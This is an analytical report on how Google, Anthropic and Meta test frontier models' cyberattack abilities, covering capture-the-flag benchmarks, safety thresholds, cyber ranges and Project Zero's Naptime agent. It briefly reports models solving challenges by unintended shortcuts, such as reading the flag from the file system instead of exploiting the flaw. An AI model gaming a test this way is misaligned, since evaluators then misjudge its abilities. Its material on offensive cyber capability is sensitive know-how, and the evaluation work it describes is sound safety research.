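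The 50 challenges still used the capture-the-flag format, so they only partly addressed the researchers' own criticism. But the researchers chose them to concentrate on the work that makes attacks expensive, whereas conventional collections cover whatever competition organisers find interesting.

### Gemini 2.0 Flash on the 50 challenges

The researchers tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of Google's smaller models. It had 30 steps per challenge, with one command per step. They ran it in their own scaffold and in one from Pattern Labs to check that the findings were consistent.

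The model solved 11 of the 50 challenges. It solved both "strawman" tasks, which only check that a model can follow instructions, and four of eight easy challenges, four of 28 medium ones and one of 12 hard ones. It failed most often because it made simple errors in command syntax or kept trying small variations on a standard strategy that wasn't working.

Success rates varied a lot by type of skill:

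- 40% for operational security, which means staying hidden
- 30% for developing malware
- 11% for gathering information
- 6% for exploiting vulnerabilities

If each challenge belongs to one group, these rates match 6 of 15, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16. The last two groups would then have one success each, which is too few to rank them.

The high score for staying hidden was the most surprising result. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that cyber tests had focused on exploitation and neglected areas such as evasion, where models show considerable potential. But they also suggested that the evasion challenges may have been easier for the model because they required fewer long sequences of perfect syntax, so the score may reflect the form of the challenges as much as the model's skill at evasion.

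Gemini did best on evasion, which the researchers linked mainly to the installation and command-and-control stages. The experts estimated that these are the two cheapest stages of an attack, so help there would save an attacker the least.

The researchers concluded that the model could not give attackers "breakthrough capabilities", and that AI at the time mainly let attackers work faster and on a larger scale. The scores support the first claim, but the second goes beyond them, because the researchers did not time the model against a human or test how many targets it could handle. The framework lists time and scalability as things to measure and is meant to give each model a "cost differential score", but the paper reports only success rates and a chart of potential cost reductions.

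### Critical capability levels and the alert threshold

Google DeepMind released its safety framework, the Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024. It defines critical capability levels (CCLs), at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra precautions. In mid-2025 there were two for cyber:

- Cyber Autonomy Level 1 covers a model that can drastically reduce the cost of complete attacks on organisations with limited security, for example by automating them.
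- Cyber Uplift Level 1 covers a model that can significantly assist with high-impact attacks and cut their overall cost by a factor of ten or more.

Google also sets an alert threshold well below each level. If a model stays under the threshold, Google considers it unlikely that any model will reach the level before the next regular round of tests. This only works if capabilities improve fairly smoothly, because a sudden jump between rounds could take a model past both the threshold and the level.

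Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1 in 2025. *Gemini 2.5* reports that the model solved 74 of 76 InterCode-CTF challenges, 11 of 13 in-house Google challenges and 1 of 13 from Hack The Box. The first two sets had become too easy and the third was still too hard to show much about whether the model was better than its predecessors.

The benchmark from the 2025 framework was more informative. Google used 48 of its challenges, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved seven of the eight easy ones, 14 of the 28 medium ones and six of the 12 hard ones. Google considered the score on the hard challenges surprisingly high because it rated them at the level of an experienced professional.

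Some of the improvement over earlier models may come from extra attempts. The scores are Pass@N, and Google gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 30 to 50 attempts per challenge but other models only 10 to 30. But the scaffold was simple compared with agents such as Naptime, which Google's Project Zero team had built, so a better scaffold might have raised the scores.

Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached neither cyber level because the model still struggled with many of the hard challenges. But the company thought a revised model might reach Cyber Uplift Level 1 within a few months, so it planned more frequent cyber tests and sped up its work on safeguards.

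On 9 April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had not yet published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A spokesperson said the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

### Gemini 3 Pro and a harder set of challenges

The next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in November 2025, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). It solved two of them with shortcuts the designers hadn't intended. Google's experts read the records and concluded that the shortcuts made the challenges only slightly easier, so they counted both as solved. Without those two, the score would be nine.

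Google had expected these challenges to become too easy for models and had already worked with its outside supplier on 13 harder ones. They simulate complete attacks, in which the model might have to study a target, break in, explore the network and break into a second system. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. It again exceeded the alert threshold, but Google concluded that it was still below Cyber Uplift Level 1.

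Google also retired its other cyber tests because they added little to what the new benchmark showed. Saturation clearly changed how the company tested, but Google replaced one hands-on test with another. In the same report, Google still used multiple-choice questions for biology and chemistry, where it treated a low score as mildly reassuring.

A model able to solve one in five such challenges would still fail all 13 about one time in 18, so a score of zero does not prove that a model has no chance. The more serious problem is that the new challenges measure whether a model can complete a whole attack, while Cyber Uplift Level 1 is about helping human attackers. Google had argued a few months earlier that doing badly on autonomous challenges doesn't rule out that kind of help. If a model can do most of the steps and a human can do the rest, the attack takes far fewer resources, but the model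 still scores zero.

Google also had results from outside testers, who found that Gemini 3 Pro was faster than people at some well-defined tasks but had more difficulty with hard ones. Google's cybersecurity experts reviewed all the results before deciding. The company weighs partial successes in that review, but the report doesn't describe how.

Google had also changed the definition of Cyber Uplift Level 1 since Gemini 2.5. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest controls. The level now refers to enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", and no longer mentions a tenfold cut in costs. Google still used estimates of attackers' costs to interpret the test results, but no longer published a figure to compare them with. It is therefore hard to say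 whether Gemini 3 Pro stayed below the level that Google had warned about in the summer.

| Model | Report | Easy | Medium | Hard | Complete attacks | Google's conclusion on cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | March 2025 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 28 | 1 of 12 | not reported | no breakthrough capabilities for attackers |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | mid-2025 | 7 of 8 | 14 of 28 | 6 of 12 | not reported | alert threshold reached, CCL not reached |
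| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | not reported | not reported | 11 of 12 | 0 of 13 | alert threshold reached, CCL not reached |

The number of hard challenges solved rose from 1 to 11 in eight months, an increase too large to be chance. However, Gemini 3 Pro could also search the web, and Google allowed up to 200 attempts on some challenges. Unlimited retries are realistic if an attacker is working on a copy of the target's software, but much less so against a live network, where the first failed attempts may alert the defenders.

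### Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon

Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), in a passage reproduced by the website ConductAtlas, reports that the model had better cyber capabilities than Gemini 3 Pro but, like Gemini 3 Pro, had reached the alert threshold and not the CCL.

By then, several models in a row had set off the alert. Under version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, an alert obliges the company to assess how close the model is to the CCL and to draw up a response plan. The plan usually involves safeguards, but the company can also raise the threshold if it judges that the model is still far from the CCL and that the risks are acceptable.

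Reaching a CCL does not prevent a release either. Google can release the model if it judges that safeguards have reduced the risk enough. This assessment must include a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe to deploy. Google may also consider whether other publicly available models are equally capable and have few safeguards, in which case its own model would add little risk.

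Google came closer to its cyber CCL with Gemini 4 Argon, announced on 30 September 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes the main finding of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), that Google "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" several thresholds, including Cyber Uplift Level 1.

This wording is hard to interpret. With Gemini 3 Pro, Google had explained that it would treat a model as having reached a CCL if it couldn't rule that out. "Approaching" a level falls short of reaching it, and every Gemini model that set off the alert was approaching the level in some sense. Still, the statement goes further than the earlier verdicts, in which Google said outright that its models had not reached the CCL.

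Google also released Gemini 4 Argon more cautiously than before. According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026), it went first to a group of trusted security defenders, who could use a version without cyber guardrails. Developers and consumers had to wait while Google strengthened its protections against misuse.

Google's announcement also reported that Argon scored 68% on CWE-bench v1, which tests vulnerability repair, and tied for first place. In a test by the security company Wiz, Argon probed live web systems without seeing their source code and did better than Google's specialised model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. Google also said that Argon had found a critical vulnerability in hospital software that earlier models had missed, but it did not name the software. These are the company's own claims. They concern tasks that both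 defenders and attackers need to do, so they are relevant to uplift in a way that a complete simulated attack is not.

### How much the cost estimates can support

A framework based on costs has a clear advantage over a plain score because it includes a claim about attackers that other people can dispute. Someone who thinks reconnaissance is cheaper than Google's experts estimated can put in a different number and see what changes. OpenAI, by contrast, does not state how a score on a challenge set leads to its High rating.

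The estimates also show how demanding the original definition of Cyber Uplift Level 1 was. Suppose stage $i$ accounts for a share $w_i$ of an attack's cost and a model removes a fraction $r_i$ of that cost. The fraction of the cost that remains is

$$1 - \sum_i w_i r_i$$

A tenfold reduction means cutting the cost of an attack to a tenth or less of the original. Based on the experts' average estimates of each stage's share of the cost, a model that did all the weaponization work for free would cut the total by a factor of only about 1.6, or about 2.2 if it also did the reconnaissance for free. To reach a factor of ten, the model would have to do all the work in the five most expensive stages. A model could therefore help attackers greatly and still be well below the level, which may be one reason Google sharpened its definition in terms of harm.

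But these calculations depend on the judgements of ten experts, who all worked at Google and were imagining how a colleague would repeat an attack. Real attackers may be much less skilled, be paid much less or already have the right tools. The high salary matters less, since it raises the cost of labour at every stage and changes each stage's share of the total cost only where an attacker also has to buy equipment.

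The assumption about skill matters more, because a stage that takes a Google expert two weeks may be impossible for a beginner at any price. If a model makes that stage possible, the beginner can carry out an attack that they couldn't before, and a cost estimate based on experts would largely miss that change.

Google also relies on judgement when it applies the estimates to a model. For Gemini 3 Pro, it went through more than ten major attacks, each with one or two specialists, and estimated how much of each stage AI could foreseeably automate. Other experts then reviewed the test results and decided whether the model had reached the CCL. With so few specialists per attack, it is hard to know how far another group would have agreed. Google acknowledges in its framework that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

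thezvi argues that expert-led assessments of this kind work if a company has a strong safety culture and fail completely if it only wants to appear safe. He considers the major companies' decisions reasonable so far, but complains that Google's Argon report often gives scores without making clear what they mean. Publishing the estimated cost reduction for each model would go some way towards meeting that complaint. Google's reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro give the number of challenges solved and the verdict, but not the estimate that connects them.

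## Anthropic's cyber tests from Claude 3 onward

Anthropic published its first cyber results in March 2024. They came from hands-on tasks, and Anthropic gave no sign that saturated cyber question sets had influenced that choice. From late 2024 its safety policy had formal thresholds for weapons and automated AI research but, unlike OpenAI's and Google's, none for cyber, so a cyber score could not by itself oblige the company to add safeguards.

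### The plan of September 2023

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. An ASL-2 model shows early signs of dangerous capabilities but isn't useful or reliable enough to add much risk. An ASL-3 model substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse or shows low-level autonomous capabilities. Anthropic used "catastrophic" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outpaced the safeguards for its level.

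Anthropic placed Claude 2 at ASL-2. It had tested a similar model for biological risks and had worked with the Alignment Research Center to assess how well the model could act on its own, but it mentioned no comparable cyber test. It named cyber threats as one form of misuse but put biological weapons first, and it expected to work with cyber experts on tests "in the near future".

For each field, Anthropic planned to work out which attackers might do what to whom, then decide which capabilities would make that much more likely, and only then choose tests. It also suggested that it could start with a simple multiple-choice test and run more thorough tests only if the model did well. The WMDP paper proposed a similar approach six months later. Anthropic's published cyber tests started with tasks rather than multiple-choice questions.

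Some of the policy's five sample autonomy tasks were cyber tasks, such as attacking a vulnerable web service and writing a program that spreads between unprotected machines. Anthropic judged that each of the five would take a human expert two to eight hours, and budgeted about $1,000 of computing per attempt. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts, and passing half the tasks would be a warning sign for ASL-3.

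### Claude 3 and a pass mark with two parts

For Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card*, the company tested a version of Claude 3 Opus, the largest model in the family, that refused fewer requests than the public version. It gave the model cyber tasks in custom environments, including capture-the-flag challenges. The pass mark for ASL-3 had two parts:

- The model had to succeed at least once in five attempts in at least two of six classes of expert-level tasks.
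- Anthropic's security experts had to judge that the successful attempts showed a security researcher's intuition.

The tasks required the model either to find an advanced vulnerability in a body of code or to write a working exploit for one.

Opus scored 30% on one of the vulnerability discovery tasks. The experts read the transcripts and were not concerned, because the model had needed substantial hints and the task assumed that the attacker had already reached the difficult last step. Anthropic concluded that Opus had not passed any of the cyber tests for ASL-3 and classified all the Claude 3 models as ASL-2.

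The numerical part of the pass mark was easy to meet, since a model that succeeds on 30% of attempts has about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five. The result therefore depended largely on the experts' judgement, and one of their two reasons concerned the test more than the model. Anthropic knew before running the test that the task began at the last step, so even a perfect score on it might have been hard to interpret.

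Without hints, Opus made no meaningful progress on any of the tests. It tried a series of generic exploits and misread parts of the code that the designers had made counterintuitive. When it received detailed hints about the structure of an exploit, it often wrote a script that needed only a few corrections to work. Anthropic thought that better prompting and further training might fix some of these failures, so the result was weak evidence of what a determined attacker could get from the model.

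Opus also failed at least three of the five autonomy tasks. Anthropic had simplified some of them, reasoning that a model that fails the simplified version would fail the full one too. Opus passed only one, a simplified task that involved setting up an imitation of Anthropic's service to collect customers' access keys.

### Two Claude 3.5 Sonnet releases without scores

Anthropic's policy required a full round of cyber, weapons and autonomy tests only when a model had used about four times the effective computing power of the last model tested, according to the company's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, fell short of this threshold, but Anthropic tested it anyway.

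The cyber tests were capture-the-flag challenges in vulnerability discovery and exploit development. Anthropic had set numerical "thresholds of concern" intended to fall below ASL-3. If the model had crossed one, a council of staff and outside experts would have decided whether to test further or strengthen the safeguards. The model stayed below all of them, and Anthropic kept it at ASL-2. But Anthropic did not publish the thresholds or the cyber scores, so readers could not tell how close the model had come to crossing one.

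Anthropic tested the upgraded October version on a wider range of challenges, covering web applications, cryptography, reverse engineering, networks and exploitation of remote software. It reported only that the model had become better at "certain types" of them. The numerical results were in the joint government report by US AISI and UK AISI.

The upgraded model could also operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Anthropic argued that this would add little to cyber risk. A novice might use it to run attack scripts through a graphical interface, but someone who needed that much help would probably lack the other knowledge required for an extreme attack. This argument is plausible for catastrophic attacks but applies much less to ordinary crime.

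### A policy without a cyber threshold

In the 2023 policy, ASL-3 covered misuse in general, including cyber misuse. In *Responsible Scaling*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, criticised this broad category. It wanted Anthropic and other companies to set separate thresholds at each safety level, for example one for biological misuse and another for cyber misuse.

Anthropic's revised policy of October 2024 was more specific but did not add a threshold for cyber. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, summarises ASL-3 as covering capabilities such as developing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons and carrying out AI research autonomously. In an overview of its safety commitments, Anthropic says it has adopted capability thresholds in those two fields and also studies other risks, including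 cybersecurity.

One reason was uncertainty about whether cyberattacks with AI help would amount to a catastrophe at all, which Anthropic acknowledged in its February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic illustrated the difficulty in its May system card for the Claude 4 models. It said that an average attack that a large company has to repair costs between a few million and tens of millions of dollars, while all attacks together cost $100 billion to $1 trillion a year.

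At $10 million each, it would take 20,000 extra attacks to cause $200 billion of damage. If attacks already cause $500 billion of damage a year, a model that increased that total by 40% would also add $200 billion. Whether a model is catastrophic by Anthropic's definition therefore depends mainly on how many more attacks people would carry out with it, and a capture-the-flag score is poor evidence of that.

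OpenAI and Google both set cyber thresholds despite the difficulty. OpenAI based its threshold on what a model can automate, and Google based its on the help a model gives attackers. Without a threshold, Anthropic kept more freedom to interpret its cyber results, and outsiders had no set level to compare its scores with.

Under Anthropic's policy, an unresolved doubt about biology was enough to trigger stronger protection, while no cyber result could have done so, however high the score. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give the kind of help with weapons that defines ASL-3, according to a summary of the weapons section of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). The company had not established that the model needed these safeguards. It was still evaluating whether its earlier protections would be enough, and said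 it might return to them.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet: challenges and ranges

In February 2025 Anthropic published a full breakdown of its cyber scores. Anthropic and outside partners had developed a series of challenges, which Anthropic described as much harder than public ones and closer to real attacks. A scoring system called SOLVE rated their difficulty from 0 to 10, based on factors such as the complexity of the code and the expertise required. Challenges counted as easy if they would take a person under three hours, and medium if they would take three to five.

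Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 13 of 23 easy challenges and 4 of 13 medium ones, compared with 11 and 2 for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic called this an increase, but a gain of two challenges in each group is within one standard error if the scores are treated as independent.

Models had up to 30 attempts at most challenges. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 79% chance of solving a challenge at least once in 30 attempts, compared with 23% in the five attempts used in the Claude 3 tests. Anthropic argued that unreliable success can matter in attacks on web applications, where an attacker can practise on a local copy and failure has little consequence. For attacks on networks, it acknowledged that success after many attempts might not help a novice who needs the model to work alone, though it could still help an expert.

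Anthropic did not run its hardest challenges on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It planned to do so only if the model solved medium challenges in networks, remote exploitation and at least one other category, or if experts judged that it greatly increased what unsophisticated attackers could do. The model solved no medium challenges in networks or remote exploitation. Skipping the hard challenges saved work but left Anthropic with no scores on them, and a model that fails a medium network challenge could still solve a hard one in cryptography.

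A model could solve a challenge without using the intended skill. In one exploitation challenge, the model found the flag in the file system and submitted it without exploiting the vulnerability. Anthropic's staff read some of the transcripts to catch such cases. The exploitation category had 13 challenges, so one shortcut like this could raise the score by about 8 percentage points.

#### Ranges with a helper program

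The card also covers three cyber ranges with 25 to 50 machines each. Anthropic treated network challenges and ranges as its main indicators of catastrophic risk, because they require a model to carry out an attack from reconnaissance to data theft. It used web, cryptography and exploitation challenges mainly as evidence about lesser harms such as ransomware.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet met every objective in two of the three ranges at least once in five attempts. It used Incalmo, software from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic that handles the low-level details of an attack while the model makes the larger decisions. Anthropic noted that Incalmo did not yet work outside these scenarios, so it treated the result as a preview of what models might soon do rather than a sign of immediate danger.

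Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) reported that models could not yet succeed in cyber ranges on their own. With the Incalmo software, however, Claude and other models could replicate an attack similar to a well-known theft of personal data from a credit reporting agency. Comparing the two results shows that the models could plan an attack but not carry out its technical steps unaided. A single score would not separate these abilities. Anthropic expected models with better reasoning to need less of the software's help.

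The same post reports that, in less than a year, Claude went from solving under a quarter of the challenges in InterCode-CTF, one of the easier tests, to solving nearly all of them. Anthropic called these high-school challenges, while Google rated them at college level. Anthropic had written additional challenges to check that the improvement did not come from solutions in the training data.

### Claude 4 and a new mixture of challenges

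Three months later, Anthropic tested the Claude 4 models, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, with a different set of tests. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had included Cybench to allow comparison with other companies' models and had not considered it "load-bearing" for its conclusions. For Claude 4, Anthropic used Cybench for general coverage and added its own network challenges and the ranges. It also began running hard challenges, 14 of them in the five main categories.

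| Category | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web applications | 7 of 8 | 11 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Cryptography | 3 of 4 | 7 of 22 | 8 of 22 |
| Remote exploitation | 5 of 13 | 3 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Reverse engineering | 0 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Networks | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Ranges, with Incalmo | 2 of 3 | not tested | better than 3.7 Sonnet on all three, no count given |

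The first column is hard to compare with the other two. Claude Sonnet 4 solved a smaller share of the web and cryptography challenges than its predecessor, almost certainly because the new set included hard ones. Anthropic also revised the time estimates behind the difficulty labels, so that an easy challenge now meant one that takes less than an hour and a half. It called all such estimates very rough.

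Opus 4 solved 23 of 29 easy challenges, 5 of 15 medium ones and 3 of 14 hard ones. Sonnet 4 solved 21, 2 and 2, respectively. Almost half of the challenges remained unsolved by either model, so the set could still measure a more capable model.

Anthropic reported that Opus 4 was the first Claude model to solve a network challenge without assistance. It also solved at least one medium challenge in networks, in remote exploitation and in two other categories. If one success in each category was enough, the model met the condition Anthropic had set in February for introducing tests aimed at ASL-4. In cyber, Anthropic used ASL-4 informally for a model that could substantially help sophisticated state-level attackers or massively scale up their operations, and ASL-3 for one that could substantially help unsophisticated attackers or scale up the operations of elite ones.

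Anthropic concluded that neither model showed "catastrophically risky capabilities in the cyber domain". It considered the improvement consistent with better coding and longer reasoning, and said cyber needed "ongoing assessment". The card describes threats at both informal levels in detail, but does not specify how many solved challenges would have changed the conclusion.

Anthropic returned to the results in July in *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025), written with Pattern Labs, whose private challenges Google was also using. The tests ranged from single challenges to complex simulated networks. Opus 4 was much better than earlier models at changing its approach when something failed. Failure to adapt had been one of the most common weaknesses of those models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and it matters more in a long attack than in a short puzzle because a plan can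 fail at more points.

By September 2025, Anthropic's system cards were organized to reflect the separation between cyber and the formal thresholds. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports the cybersecurity evaluations separately from the analyses of dangerous weapons and autonomous AI research that the Responsible Scaling Policy required.

### From scores to flaws in real software

Anthropic's emphasis changed with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In a post on the day of the release, Anthropic wrote that AI models could now find "high-severity vulnerabilities at scale" and that Opus 4.6 was notably better at this than earlier models. Anthropic had previously concluded that its models fell short of a dangerous level. It now argued that defenders should secure as much code as possible while they still had the chance.

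Finding flaws in real software is good evidence of a model's cyber ability in some respects. The model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody knew about, and there is no maximum score to reach. A previously unknown flaw in widely used software is also useful to an attacker, unlike a flag from a competition.

A count of flaws is a much weaker measurement than a benchmark, though, because nobody knows how many the model missed. The count also depends on how much code the company searched, how much computing it paid for and how much its staff helped. Once developers have fixed a flaw, testers can't repeat the same search with the next model on the current software. Finding a flaw also doesn't show that a model can exploit it, which is why OpenAI asked for working attacks when it tested GPT-6 Astra.

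Two months after Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 3*, an online summary of the cyber part of the system card, Anthropic ran the benchmarks without extended thinking, the mode in which a model reasons at length before answering. The model still solved all 35 tasks selected from Cybench, and Anthropic called the benchmark saturated.

Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to vetted partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing, because its cyber capabilities could help attackers as well as defenders. This is the clearest sign that cyber evidence could decide a release without a threshold. Anthropic relied on its own judgement, and no published rule would have predicted the decision. OpenAI, by contrast, first gave Astra a formal rating of Critical and then released it in stages.

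The company also built classifiers, small programs that monitor what people ask the model to do. *Section 3* lists three categories of request:

- prohibited uses with almost no legitimate purpose, such as developing computer worms
- high-risk uses that are sometimes legitimate, such as developing exploits
- uses that are often legitimate but could do harm, such as finding vulnerabilities

Anthropic used the classifiers only to monitor use of Mythos Preview, because every user was a trusted defender. It planned to block prohibited uses and most high-risk uses in later models for the general public.

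Anthropic acted on that plan in June 2026. Its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. In practice, cyber and biology thus received the same kind of protection, regardless of their status in the policy.

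The policy had moved away from fixed safety levels by then. The version that took effect in February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), centres on a safety roadmap and regular risk reports with outside review, and puts its notes on the levels in an appendix.

At the start of October 2026, the newest model in Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) was Claude Sonnet 5.5, a faster and cheaper companion to Opus 5.5. Anthropic lists bug fixing, a skill that overlaps with finding vulnerabilities, among the model's main strengths.

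### Why biology kept its question sets

Anthropic used question sets for longer in its biology tests than in its cyber tests, and they had a formal role in biology from the start. For Claude 3, one warning sign was a 25% improvement over Claude 2.1 on either of two sets, a multiple-choice test of harmful knowledge and a set of questions about designing viruses. Another was a gain of more than 25% in accuracy when non-experts answered advanced questions with the model's help, compared with using only Google. Anthropic found a minor gain in that trial and kept the model at ASL-2.

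A year later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly above its predecessor on all four tested parts of LAB-Bench, the multiple-choice set that US AISI had also used. Anthropic considered the benchmark saturated and no longer accepted a score on it as grounds for ruling out the ASL-3 safety level. The model had also passed the human baseline on a test of practical virology.

A third set, of 33 questions about biological weapons, was not yet saturated. Outside experts marked the answers by hand. Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat the specialists on 17 questions, short of Anthropic's threshold of more than 80%, or 27. Anthropic still used all three sets to test Claude 4, including LAB-Bench, which it had already declared saturated.

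Anthropic probably kept the question sets for much the same reason as OpenAI. Its weapons threshold concerned people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. Some of what these people lack is knowledge that questions can test. Anthropic can also ask specialists the same questions and compare their answers with the model's.

Anthropic also went beyond question-based tests in biology. In a 12-hour trial over two days, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those with access to Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 2.1 times as high as those without. Anthropic considered the risk acceptable up to 2.8 times, and every plan still contained critical errors. Anthropic was unsure how much hands-on laboratory skill matters compared with knowledge, and said expert-level answers might not translate into real ability.

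## Meta's CyberSecEval and Google Project Zero's answer to it

Meta released its cyber test suite, CyberSecEval, in December 2023 as software that anyone could run, and extended it in April 2024, July 2024 and 2025. In June 2024 two members of Project Zero, the Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, tested models on its problems under different conditions. On one group of problems, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.05 in Meta's paper to a perfect 1.00.

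According to the 2026 review *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, CyberSecEval is the longest-running cybersecurity test suite for language models, and each release added new kinds of tests without replacing the old ones.

### Insecure code and requests for help

The first version, *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023), measured how often a model writes insecure code and how often it agrees to help with a cyberattack.

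To test whether models write insecure code, Meta's researchers searched open-source programs for 50 known kinds of bad practice. They then gave each model the ten lines before a flawed passage and let it continue, or asked it in words to write something similar. Seven models from Meta and OpenAI produced insecure code 30% of the time on average. Models that were better at programming did so more often, perhaps because they had learned the bad habits in their training data more thoroughly.

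The attack test had 1,000 requests, 100 for each of ten categories in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. Other language models judged whether each reply would help an attacker. The seven models gave helpful replies to just over half the requests.

A model can look safe on this test either because it refuses every request or because it is too weak to write useful code. Meta's Code Llama models complied more often than its general Llama 2 models, which Bhatt and colleagues suspected was due to both greater ability and lighter safety training. Anthropic reduced this ambiguity a few months later by testing a version of Claude 3 Opus that refused fewer requests. Meta's team also looked only at single replies and did not check whether the advice in them would add up to a working attack. The results therefore help a company judge how easily people could misuse its product, but they are poor evidence of how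 capable an attacker the model could be.

### Exploitation problems with a single answer

In *CyberSecEval 2*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) reran the attack requests on newer models and found that average compliance had fallen from 52% to 28%, which they thought was because developers had added safety training. They also introduced tests of whether users could talk a model out of its instructions or get it to attack the computer where it runs code.

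The most important addition was a set of exploitation problems. The model received a program of about 100 lines with a security flaw and had to write an input that exploited the flaw. A generator produced most of the programs at random, so a model could not have memorised them.

| Problem type | Language | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that satisfy a program's conditions | C, Python, JavaScript | share of conditions met |
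| Attacks on a database through its input (SQL injection) | Python | 1 or 0 |
| Basic buffer overflow, writing past the end of a block of memory | C | 0, 0.5 or 1 |
| A wider range of memory errors | C and C++ | 1 or 0 |

Bhatt and colleagues thought WMDP-Cyber, CyberMetric and SecQA were important for measuring how well models retrieve security information, and offered their own tests as a complement that measures what models do. They did not say the question sets were saturated, and WMDP-Cyber was still far from it.

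Models with strong general coding skills did best on the new problems, but none did well. Most scored zero on the SQL injection problems, though GPT-4 Turbo scored 20%, and most scored zero on buffer overflows. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models "have a ways to go before performing well on this benchmark" and were unlikely to disrupt attack or defence in their present state. They expected scores to improve as models got better at reasoning and coding.

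### Project Naptime

Project Zero researchers Glazunov and Brand (2024) praised Meta's problems for their random generation and clear outcomes, which they considered a better measure of precision than multiple-choice answers. But they objected to how Meta posed the problems. The prompt gave the model a whole source file and required one answer in a fixed format, with no reasoning. A human researcher would form a guess, test it and revise it many times. Glazunov and Brand warned that if models could not work this way, testers could overlook a breakthrough in what models can do.

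They proposed five principles for testing whether models can find vulnerabilities:

- Let the model reason at length.
- Let it interact with the program, so that it can correct near misses.
- Give it specialist tools, such as a debugger and a way to run its own scripts.
- Choose tasks whose solutions a program can check with certainty.
- Run several independent attempts, because a model rarely explores more than one idea efficiently in a single run.

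Naptime, their agent, followed these principles. It could browse the code, run Python, watch the program in a debugger and submit a solution for automatic checking. Each run lasted up to 16 steps. Glazunov and Brand had been working on it since mid-2023, so they did not design it for Meta's benchmark.

Project Zero tested Naptime on CyberSecEval's two memory categories, since Naptime focused on C and C++ code. With Naptime, GPT-4 Turbo solved every buffer overflow problem within ten attempts. On the category covering a wider range of memory errors, its score rose from 0.16 in Meta's paper to 0.76 with 20 attempts.

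### Where the gains came from

Several things changed between Meta's published scores and Naptime's best ones. Meta averaged the scores of separate answers, while Naptime's scores counted the best of many attempts. Glazunov and Brand also added two Gemini models that Meta had not tested on these problems, and left out the Mistral models because they could not get them to work reliably in the agent. They ran Meta's prompt with the same models and numbers of attempts, so readers can separate some of the effects.

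| Problems | Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Buffer overflow | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Buffer overflow | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Buffer overflow | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
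| Wider memory errors, corrected | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Wider memory errors, corrected | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Wider memory errors, corrected | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Wider memory errors, corrected | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.58 |

On buffer overflows, the extra attempts explain little of GPT-4 Turbo's gain. With Meta's prompt, it scored only 0.20 in 20 attempts, all of it half credit for partial solutions. A single Naptime run scored 0.71. A run gives the model more chances than a single answer does, since it can test an idea and correct itself along the way, but Glazunov and Brand wanted to measure that difference.

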